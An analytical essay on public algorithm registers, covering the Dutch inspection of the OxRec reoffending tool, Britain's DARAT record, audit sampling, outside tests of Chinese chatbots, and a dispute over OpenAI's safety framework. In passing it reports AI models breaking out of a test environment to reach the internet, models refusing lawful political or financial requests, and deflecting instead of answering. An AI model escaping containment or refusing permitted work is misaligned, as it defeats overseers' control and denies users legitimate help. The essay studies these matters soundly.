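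For an older study, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks asked a diverse group of British citizens how the public sector could be open about its algorithms. The participants' priority was information that people could find and understand. According to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes open government, the public research behind the British standard found that people might not look for the information themselves, but they liked the idea that it was available and wanted specialists to scrutinise it for them.

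These people were reacting to a proposal. Britain had very few real records for years afterwards. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. People who approved of the plan might not feel the same about an actual page on fraud scoring.

Most people can reasonably leave the scrutiny of a register to specialists, but this only works if specialists use the records. The Dutch overseers and campaigners whom Nieuwenhuizen interviewed did not find theirs useful. British records are longer than most, so British specialists may get more out of them, but there seems to be no equivalent study of the journalists, lawyers and charities who would have to read them. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes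 research on the filers' side by the responsible British department, covering how public-sector teams deal with the process and how to balance openness against security, including cyber threats.

### A show of openness or a useful discipline

In 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the new registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, arguing that they could help cities treat AI as an ordinary public utility and let people monitor it. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that the registers were closer to "ethics theater".

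At the time, the two registers had eight entries between them, mostly for uses such as chatbots and parking control. Neither covered policing or welfare, where automated systems had done the most harm. Amsterdam listed its own crowd-monitoring cameras, but not the police trials of facial recognition in the same places. In 2021 the city took two entries off the register's main page, including one about recognising people's gait to enforce social distancing. Cath and Jansen could not find out why. They feared that a list of harmless systems would make government AI look harmless in general, and that the debate would skip whether a city should use such systems at all.

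In a commentary drawing on their fieldwork in the Netherlands, Cath and Jansen called registers a laudable first step. Nieuwenhuizen's interviews later supported their central claim about selective disclosure. Their expectation that registers would omit the most sensitive uses has held up less well. The city in the Avola study lists the welfare tool it labels high-risk, and Britain's register has an entry for the benefit-fraud model. Cath and Jansen also worried about how a harmless-looking list affects public opinion, but no one has measured how readers' views change.

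The evidence that registers instil discipline comes from the organisations that file entries. ICTU's respondents reported that registering makes organisations more aware of the algorithms they use. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), the Dutch consumer and competition authority partly credits the national register with giving it a clearer picture of its algorithms and their purposes. The article is on a government website that promotes such projects, so it was unlikely to feature an agency that had learned nothing. The claim is still plausible, because an agency has to find its algorithms before it can describe them.

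Both readings can be true of the same register, since an office might learn a good deal from filling in its record and then publish a version that outsiders learn almost nothing from. But the two readings support different policies. If most of the benefit is internal, a confidential inventory might deliver it without the public attention that makes offices hold back their sensitive systems. But a confidential list has no outside readers to notice what is missing, and officials may put less effort into a form that only colleagues will see. Requiring offices to file may matter more than publishing the records, since British departments filed in large numbers only once they had to.

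If filling in a record makes officials more careful, some of them should have changed something as a result, for example by starting an assessment, adding a human check or retiring a tool. Nobody has yet checked whether they did. The 5% figure seems to count against such an effect, because officials who had thought hard about rights would probably have had an assessment to mention more often. A researcher could ask 50 offices when they began their assessments and when they first drafted their records. Assessments that began soon after the drafts would be much better evidence of the effect than officials' memories of having reflected.

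## What inspectors and investigators found in registered systems

Interviews help explain why filers leave things out, but they can't establish whether a declared safeguard exists. That requires examining the system or its files. A few inspectors and researchers have compared register records with this kind of evidence.

The table illustrates the four types of divergence with an invented record in which a benefits office states that a caseworker reviews every score.

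| Type | What an investigator finds |
|---|---|
| Out of date | Caseworkers reviewed every score when the office filed, but they stopped last year |
| Incomplete | Caseworkers do review every score, but they have thirty seconds for each |
| Untested | Nobody has checked whether the reviews ever catch an error |
| False | No caseworker has ever reviewed a score |

A false statement misleads readers from the day it is published. An out-of-date record may come from an office that was careful at first and then forgot to update it. An untested claim may turn out to be true.

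### The Dutch probation service

The best-documented case is OxRec, a reoffending-risk tool from Oxford University. The three Dutch probation organisations use it when they advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicts. A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions, and the program returns the person's probability of reoffending within two years and a label of low, medium or high risk. Officers used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

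The Dutch justice inspectorate examined OxRec from January to October 2025 and published its findings in February 2026 in Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. The inspectors read the program's code, version history and design documents, and compared them with the formulas that OxRec's developers had published. They found three software faults, all dating from the tool's introduction in 2018:

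1. The program applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and the other way round. Prisoners' scores came out too low and other people's too high.
2. It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because of the first fault, these people then got the prisoners' formula after all, so the two errors cancelled out.
3. It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the score for general reoffending, when the published weight was 0.571. People with drug problems therefore scored too low.

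Fixing only the first fault would give short-term prisoners the wrong formula. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the state secretary for justice writes that the service repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other changes. The letter does not list those changes, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the second fault.

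The service had also left out two of OxRec's original variables. It removed migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would breach the Dutch constitution. Everyone instead gets 30.75% of the weight that a person with a migration background would have received, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had a migration background. The service also runs the tool as if nobody had a severe mental illness, and officers can't enter one. Filling in an average can give the right total for a whole population, but it makes nearly every individual's score slightly wrong. The inspectors objected to this method and said the service should have retrained the model without these variables.

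#### How large the errors were

The inspectors estimated the effect by simulation. They took every possible combination of answers and compared the scores with and without the faults.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
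| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, a probability of 30% to 49% counts as medium risk. A score of 34% instead of the correct 39% leaves the label unchanged, but a score of 27% instead of 32% changes it from medium to low. The score was always at least slightly wrong, and in about 21% of combinations the error was large enough to change the label.

*Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (Dutch News, 2026) describes the system as wrong 20% of the time, a broader claim than the inspectors' measurements support. The inspectors gave every combination of answers the same weight, so a profile that fits thousands of people counted as much as one that fits nobody. Among real suspects and convicts, the share with a wrong label could be higher or lower than the inspectors' 21%.

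"Wrong" here also means different from the intended formula. The inspectors did not test which version better predicted who reoffended. Even the intended version predicts only modestly well. In the Dutch validation study, its area under the curve, a standard measure, was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The 0.68 means that OxRec gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

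The letter to parliament attributes the 21% to the software faults alone. The inspectors' figure also includes the effects of what they call methodological faults, and in their conclusions they name the two omitted variables as a cause alongside the software. Repairing the code would therefore not remove the whole error. Part of the 21% may come from ignoring migration background, a decision few people would want to reverse.

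Nobody knows how many people got a different sentence because of the faults. The inspectors did not study how the faults affected the service's advice, and the state secretary argued that nobody can now reconstruct the officers' judgements. Jessica Westerik, who directs the largest of the three organisations, could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

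The scores may be easier to reconstruct. The inspectors note that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it has collected since 2018, which suggests that the old answers still exist. Running them through the corrected formula would show how many real people got the wrong label, replacing the simulated 21%. It would also identify the cases in which an officer had adopted that label, and lawyers could start with those.

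#### The dispute over Swedish data

The inspectors also criticised the service for relying on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, called this criticism incorrect, saying his team had revised the model for the Dutch prison and probation population and published the results (NL Times, 2026).

The Dutch study found that OxRec's scores were too high, so the developers lowered everyone's score in the same way, which corrects the average. But the relative weights of factors such as age and drug use still come from data on the Swedish prisoners, and the Dutch service applies them to suspects whom no court has convicted. The service also defines 11 of the 13 variables differently. In Sweden, a person counted as employed after at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch definition also includes volunteering and caring for children.

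#### What the register entries claimed

OxRec had no entry in the Dutch register during the inspection. The service planned to publish one before the end of 2025, and it did. The tool appears three times because each of the three organisations has its own record. The version dated 15 December 2025 on the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* page is detailed enough to check the service's statements one by one.

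| What the service stated | What the inspectors or the ministry reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The court and the client can see OxRec's results | All advisory reports state the score and the category | Confirmed |
| Scientists chose the weights, and a Dutch study validated the tool before use | This is true of the published formula, but the program differed from it | Incomplete |
| The questions cover health, age, previous offences, education, social environment and similar topics | Income and a neighbourhood score also count | Incomplete |
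| There is always meaningful human intervention | Officers can overrule the tool, but its design and their training push them towards its answer | Untested |
| The service carried out a data-protection impact assessment | None covered OxRec by October 2025, and the service had only commissioned one by February 2026 | False, or a translation error |

The validation study tested a formula, not the program that was supposed to contain it and that gave courts their scores. The service had too few software tests to notice that the program differed from the formula. A reader who saw "validated" in the record would naturally have assumed that the scores courts received had been validated.

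The organisations' boards had known about the problems since the inspectorate warned them in July 2025. The service used the record's free-text field on risk management to describe staff training and the validation study. It did not mention the swapped formulas, although the tool had by then produced wrong scores for seven years.

The statement about the impact assessment needs more caution because the register's English text is a machine translation. A Dutch sentence meaning that an assessment is under way could easily come out as "is carried out", and that reading would fit the letter to parliament. The service had assessed its advisory process as a whole, but the inspectors found no mention of algorithms in that assessment. The record's separate field for impact assessments is blank, so a researcher who counted only that field would reach a different answer from one who read the text.

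The missing variables matter because the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, as the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020. The Dutch human rights institute regards both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, and permits them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The service had argued that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect also suggests that the tool hardly needs the variable. The inspectors concluded that the current use was prohibited, while the ministry left the question to further research. No one has measured whether OxRec disadvantages people with a migration background.

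#### Do officers really decide?

The service's claim of meaningful human intervention is harder to judge. Officers' final assessments matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, so officers disagreed with it roughly 9,600 times a year. That is good evidence that they can overrule it.

The match rate doesn't show how independent the other 78% of assessments were. The software displays OxRec's result and immediately asks for the officer's own assessment, which can lead officers to start from the tool's answer. In a training podcast, the service told officers that their judgement alone was as reliable as tossing a coin. The inspectors interviewed only five officers, but some reported giving OxRec as much weight as their own view, or letting it settle doubtful cases.

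The service says in the register that research shows officers use OxRec as intended. It gives no reference, but may mean a 2021 study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam that the inspectors also discuss. The university concluded that OxRec was not decisive, but also found that OxRec and the person's criminal history influenced officers' final judgement more than any other factor. For violent reoffending, OxRec had the most influence.

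In a small experiment, the software could ask a random half of officers to enter their assessment before they see the OxRec score. If they agreed with OxRec much less often than the other half, this would show that seeing the score shapes officers' judgement.

#### Changes after the report

The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its report. Two of the three records had changed the day before and now gave the tool's status as "In development". The Salvation Army's probation branch changed its record on 16 February, and the later version in the Algorithm Register also has no start date. A reader who found that version in the spring would have taken OxRec for a new tool not yet in use, although it had been used for almost eight years.

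"Retired" would also have been inaccurate, because the service intends to bring OxRec back after the repairs. But any of the free-text fields could have held a sentence about the pause. Apart from the status and the start date, the Salvation Army's text is nearly identical to the December record, including the promise of meaningful human intervention.

Anyone studying divergence therefore needs dated copies of the records, because someone who looked only at the February version would wrongly conclude that the service had never declared OxRec in use.

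The inspectors and the service also disagree about whether OxRec is AI. The service filed it under "impactful algorithms", arguing that it is not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectors consider it a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, whose main requirements would apply to it from August 2030. They also describe it as a linear regression model, a type that the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the definition of AI. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. Until a court or regulator decides, the service's choice of category is better treated as legally disputed than as false.

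### DARAT, a record that stood still

No official has inspected DARAT, a British police tool that would grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The evidence about it comes from the 2022 record and from what others later learned about the project.

In an unusually frank record, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police state that DARAT is still in development and plays no part in decisions. They report that the existing questionnaire, DASH, put only 46.83% of cases in the right risk category. An early version of DARAT did 20 percentage points better, but would still have misjudged about a third of cases. The comparison favours DARAT because the developers scored both tools against outcome categories they had designed for it.

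The 46 risks in the record, which Pi and colleagues call "risk factors", are dangers of the tool itself, such as bias, missing data and misuse, not warning signs of abuse. The forces describe a mitigation for each, though many of these are only plans. They had not solved a problem with retraining. If the tool flags a dangerous household and the police prevent an attack, that household looks harmless in next year's data, and the model learns to underrate the risk in similar households. The usual remedy is to leave some cases outside the system for comparison, which is hard to defend when those cases involve victims of abuse. The forces wrote that they would have to find a solution before anyone used the model.

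The forces had promised to provide the missing impact assessments, one on the algorithm and one on equality, after they finished the design and before anyone used the tool. Pi and colleagues say the project is on hold, citing a report by Amnesty International UK.

If the project stopped before the design was finished, the police forces have not broken their promise, because the assessments were not yet due. The missing assessments are then weak evidence of carelessness about rights. The record is out of date, however, because its readers would believe that the police are still building DARAT.

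The consequences are also smaller than in the OxRec case, since no victim or suspect ever received a DARAT score in a real investigation. But the stale record distorts the picture of British policing. In its *Response* to a freedom-of-information request, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated that police forces had submitted only two records, one for DARAT and one for an exploratory analysis of sexual convictions by West Midlands Police. Someone who used the register to find out which algorithms the police rely on would have found a stalled project and a piece of research.

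Local forces have no duty to file entries and little reason to revise old ones. Outsiders might still learn why the work stopped, because the forces offered to release the minutes of the ethics committee that had reviewed DARAT three times.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

OxRec and DARAT were not picked at random, so the discrepancies between their records and reality don't show that every record is inaccurate. The inspectorate chose the probation service after a preliminary study had found risks, including the old complaint about discrimination. It listed seven algorithms there and examined only the four that predict reoffending, because errors in those could do the most harm.

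Suspicion can raise the apparent rate a great deal. Let *p* be the share of all records that diverge, and let *r* be how many times likelier inspectors are to choose a diverging record than a sound one. If they detect every divergence, the share they find is

f = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + 1 − p)

Suppose that 10% of records diverge and that inspectors are five times likelier to pick one of those. Then

f = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%

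If inspectors are twenty times more likely to pick a bad record than a good one, 69% of the records they inspect will be bad. The true rate is 10% in both examples. We can't calculate the rate among all records from the inspected cases because we don't know *r*, how many times more likely inspectors are to pick a bad record.

Publicity also distorts the picture, because sound results attract less attention. The inspectors found no software faults in the other three tools they examined, which predict reoffending by male sex offenders. However, two of the three have no Dutch validation, and none had a data-protection assessment. Dutch News reported that the service had stopped using "the systems", but the service paused only OxRec. The British watchdog's check on nationality in the benefit-advances model also supports a declared safeguard and should be counted alongside the failures.

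OxRec had a peer-reviewed validation study and trained users, yet it produced wrong scores for seven years. This single case is enough to show that such safeguards do not rule out this kind of error.

### What a random-sample audit would involve

An auditor could estimate how often records diverge from the systems they describe by checking the safeguards declared in a random sample of records against the systems themselves. It is unclear whether any government has done this. The Dutch audit office did not verify the answers behind its 5% figure, and the errors that American auditors found in federal inventories are weak evidence of whether the listed safeguards were actually in place.

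A small audit would take little work. NASA's spokeswoman told FedScoop that every one of the agency's AI uses had completed an impact assessment. An auditor could pick 60 of NASA's 425 uses at random and ask for each assessment. If NASA produced all 60, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all the assessments were missing. If 12 were missing, the best estimate would be 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 32%.

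Such a check would have exposed the missing assessment for OxRec within days, but not the swapped formulas, which inspectors found only by comparing the code with a published paper. The inspection, including interviews and legal analysis, took ten months for four tools, so nobody is likely to do it for hundreds of records. A practical audit would request documents for a large random sample and inspect the code of a few systems chosen at random from that sample. The code inspections would give only a rough rate of faults, but it would not be biased by selecting systems already under suspicion.

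The state secretary for digital affairs has asked the Dutch government's internal audit service to test the register. If the auditors choose the records themselves, at random, and ask to see the evidence behind them, their result will be the first Dutch figure that can be applied to the whole register.

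## What outside tests of registered products show

A researcher can test a public chatbot or image generator just by using it, whereas auditors need the organisation's cooperation to check a record against a system's files. The researcher draws products at random from a register, chooses something to count for each declared or required safeguard, and then uses each product as a member of the public would.

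No published study is known to have chosen the products it tested from a register. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, test well-known Chinese models that researchers picked by hand. They are good evidence about those models but only weak evidence about the other services on the Chinese lists.

### Turning a safeguard into a number

| Safeguard | What an outsider can count |
|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses questions it should refuse | Refusals in a set of such questions |
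| The chatbot answers ordinary questions | Refusals in a set of ordinary questions |
| The service labels what it generates | Files with a visible label, and files with a label in the metadata |
| The app displays the filed model's name and number | Apps with the notice, and numbers that match the regulator's list |
| People can appeal | Whether a route exists, but not what happens to an appeal |
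| Staff review each decision | Nothing |

Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 980 of 1,000 prompts, the questions or instructions that a user types. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percentage points, so the true pass rate is probably between 97.1% and 98.9%.

If the chatbot fails none of 300 prompts, the same formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. The better question is how high the failure rate *p* could be before a clean run of 300 became unlikely, with a probability of only 5%:

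(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with one bad answer in every hundred.

Both calculations treat the prompts as independent, but test sets often contain many wordings of the same question. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 questions in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question. The effective sample is then 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182 prompts, and the margin grows from 0.9 to about 2 points.

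These margins also apply to only one product. A team that can run 60,000 prompts could put them all to one chatbot, or put 300 to each of 200 chatbots drawn from the register. The first plan gives a very precise result for one company's chatbot. With the second, if 20 of the 200 fail, the team can estimate that 10% of all the chatbots on the register would fail, give or take about 4 percentage points.

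Chance affects the official Chinese test too. A service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would still reach the 2024 technical document's 90% threshold in about 17% of samples of 1,000. Companies can try again, and over five fresh samples the same service would have a 60% chance of passing at least once without improving. Retrying would hardly help a service at 85%. A filing number is therefore decent evidence that a service was near or above the threshold when officials checked it.

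### Refusals and political filtering

The test closest to the filing rules is in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute had compiled 2,100 of the questions as a public benchmark for generative AI services, and the team wrote the other 203 about China's constitution. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and legal experts used the 2024 document to correct a sample of the cases on which the three disagreed.

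The team reports individual scores for ten of the models:

| Model | Developer's country | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | United States | 98.3% |
| Qwen3 | China | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | United States | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 91.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | United States | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | China | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 76.0% |
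| Yi 34B | China | 73.2% |

Three of the five Chinese models and two of the five American ones scored above 90%. Five of the 11 foreign models in the full set of 20 met the threshold. Claude has the highest score in the table although Anthropic doesn't offer it in China, so a high score does not show that the filing process produced the good behaviour. The Chinese models averaged higher scores in all six question categories. Their lead was largest on the constitution and "core socialist values", and small on commercial misconduct.

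The two low Chinese scores are weak evidence that filed products fail, because Yi 34B came out before the 2024 document existed and DeepSeek 7B is far smaller than the models behind DeepSeek's own chatbot.

To check the automated judges, three legal experts marked 249 answers. The reported accuracy figures imply that the judges missed one of 22 violations and raised two false alarms among the other 227 answers. These error rates are low, but they matter when comparing the highest-scoring models. A false-alarm rate of 0.9% would account for more than 40% of the failures the judges found in Qwen3's answers, so the gap between 98.3% and 98.0% is not meaningful. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

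The test matches the filing rules on language, subject matter and approximate size, but it replaces each company's own question bank with a common one and leaves out the officials' hands-on trial. It also focuses on risky content, so it can't show whether a service stays within the 5% limit on refusing ordinary questions.

#### The same request in two countries

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured political filtering more directly. The team wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition or criticising a policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. They gave all 216 prompts, in English, to ten models, including four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6)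 and four American ones.

| Setting | Refusals, Chinese models | Refusals, American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, drew up a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. Because the requests were otherwise identical, general caution can't explain the difference. The Chinese models refused requests for help organising people more often (59.7%) than requests for help expressing an opinion (32.6%). They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government.

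When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between the Chinese and foreign settings shrank from 62 points to about 20. Part of the reason is that the models often deflected instead of refusing, for instance by giving heavily qualified advice. They did this in 23% of the answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A tester who worked only in English, or counted only refusals, would misjudge the product that people in China use.

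Whether an 86% refusal rate complies with the standard depends on how officials would class a lawful petition. If it is a question that services should refuse, 86% is below the 95% minimum. If it is an ordinary question, 86% is far above the 5% maximum. Only the unpublished question banks could settle this. The experiment is strong evidence that these models filter politically, but almost no evidence about whether they meet the standard.

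Liu and colleagues also caution that they can't identify the cause of the filtering, which may be the filing rules, the training data or a developer's own caution. Their comparison of Chinese and American models as groups can establish little because it covers only eight models. The Chinese models refused political requests more often, relative to other harmful requests, by 18.4 points. But there are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them give a gap at least that large.

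An earlier study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), likewise found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere. It separated error messages, canned replies and model-generated refusals. Some of the model-generated refusals only stated that the model had no information about the person, and a careless count would have recorded them as censorship.

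### Labels on generated content

Labels should be much easier to test, because deciding whether an image has one takes little judgement. China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they require generated text, images, audio and video to have both an explicit label that people can notice and an implicit one in the metadata.

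No known test measures how well Chinese services follow this rule, but researchers have run similar checks on other platforms. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) audits labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube against EU law, and *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) checks synthetic images on TikTok and Meta's platforms. Both studies cover sites that show content from many sources. A test of China's filed services would instead examine the tools that generate the content.

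A tester could generate 100 images with each service, save them exactly as delivered, and count visible and metadata labels separately. If all 100 had a label, the true share of unlabeled images would probably be under 3%. Text would be harder to test because a chatbot's reply often isn't a file that can be downloaded and inspected.

Labelling and filing are separate duties, so a missing label would break the labelling rule without making the company's filing false. But if a company skips a requirement that anyone can check, there is little reason to trust what it wrote about requirements that no one can check.

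### OpenAI's risk tiers

A published promise lets outsiders compare a developer's own words with what it releases, which the Chinese lists don't. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify it.

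OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for the law in May 2026, covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes models that evade their developer's control. For most of these, it defines three tiers of increasing capability.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, then looked for the tiers in the safety documents for OpenAI's next three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the documents don't mention the tiers or have sections for the four risks. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". But the Midas Project says the older policy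 has no assessment of loss of control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The wording of the promise only partly supports the watchdog. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it is still developing a method for harmful manipulation. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" at launch, in the model's safety document "or in other reporting". It does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each risk, so the missing tiers alone are weak evidence of a breach. The lack of anything on loss of control is harder to defend, because OpenAI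 lists it among the risks it currently assesses. OpenAI could answer most of the complaint by pointing to a published loss-of-control assessment for each model.

An earlier dispute was also about wording. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its policy required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests had not shown, but conceded that the policy's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out such autonomy, and OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it.

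In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the state was suing OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The announcement alleges that the company developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, but it is not a ruling on the tiers.

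The advocacy group ARI had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The tiers dispute fits that prediction, since a non-profit spotted the gap and a magazine reported it. But the non-profit could spot it only because the promise was public and specific. If a Chinese company dropped a test it had described in its self-assessment, no outsider would know to look.

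### Why tests and filings are hard to compare

Companies and outside testers use different questions, so a 95% score from one isn't directly comparable to a 95% score from the other. Researchers can't rerun the official test without the filers' private question banks and self-assessments, and a low score on an outside test may only mean that its questions were harder. The public benchmark that Cui and colleagues used is the best available substitute.

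Products also change after filing. China's lists record model families, so Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max have no records of their own to test against. Bit Wise's interviews suggest that the regulator stays in contact with providers after launch, so a service may tighten its filters on official advice while its record remains the same. A test needs a date and a version number, and even then it describes a newer product than the filing does.

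Testers often use a programming interface, or run an open model on their own computers, because that is quicker than typing into an app, but the results can differ. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 purely financial questions as "high risk" through its developer's interface, but answered all 20 when the same requests went through another company's service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, cites 2025 work by Naseh and colleagues that also found differences between the online and local versions of Chinese models. However, models that others distilled from DeepSeek's R1 kept some of its political filtering, so not all of the filtering happens at the interface.

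Tests of filed safeguards should use the version the public uses, because a filing covers a service, including any filters around the model. An open copy running on a laptop may lack those filters. It can also be unclear which service to test. Baidu's ERNIE, for example, has one algorithm filing for its consumer app and website and another for its products for business clients.

Outside China, the larger difficulty is that the public can't use most registered systems directly. Anyone can question a ministry's chatbot, but nobody outside the Department for Work and Pensions can submit test cases to its benefit-advances model. A tester can look for an appeals address, much as the students in New York looked for audit reports on employers' websites, but finding an address doesn't show whether anybody reads the appeals. Inspection is the only real way to check human review, appeals and staff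 training.

### A test drawn from the register

The Chinese list of filed services is the best place to start, because filing is compulsory and the products are public. A researcher could test 200 of the 1,245 services, chosen at random. Each service would have only a 16% chance of selection, so the sample would probably miss Doubao and most other popular chatbots. Testing the ten most-used services as well, and reporting them separately, would cover what most people use without distorting the estimate for the whole list.

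The test would first show how many of the 200 sampled products still exist, which the regulator's running totals don't include. If 30 had disappeared, an estimated 15% of the whole list would be gone, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The tester would then ask each surviving chatbot 300 ordinary questions in Chinese through its public app, on subjects such as cooking, schoolwork and local history. For a service with a 5% refusal rate, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points, so the test would detect a service that refuses a tenth of ordinary questions. For services that make images, audio or video, the tester would check the labels on 100 generated files. The tester could also check a similar sample from the list of registered applications to see whether each app displays the right filing number.

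This version of the test leaves out the questions a chatbot is supposed to refuse. The authorities care most about these questions, but the right answers depend on an unpublished question bank, and asking them from an account in China could get the tester into trouble. Testing ordinary questions and labels requires no unpublished material or political judgement. Two Chinese speakers should still code the replies without knowing which service wrote them, and count deflections separately from refusals.

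The team should publish half of the questions with the results and keep the rest for a second round six months later. If scores improved only on the published half, the companies would have tuned their products to those questions.
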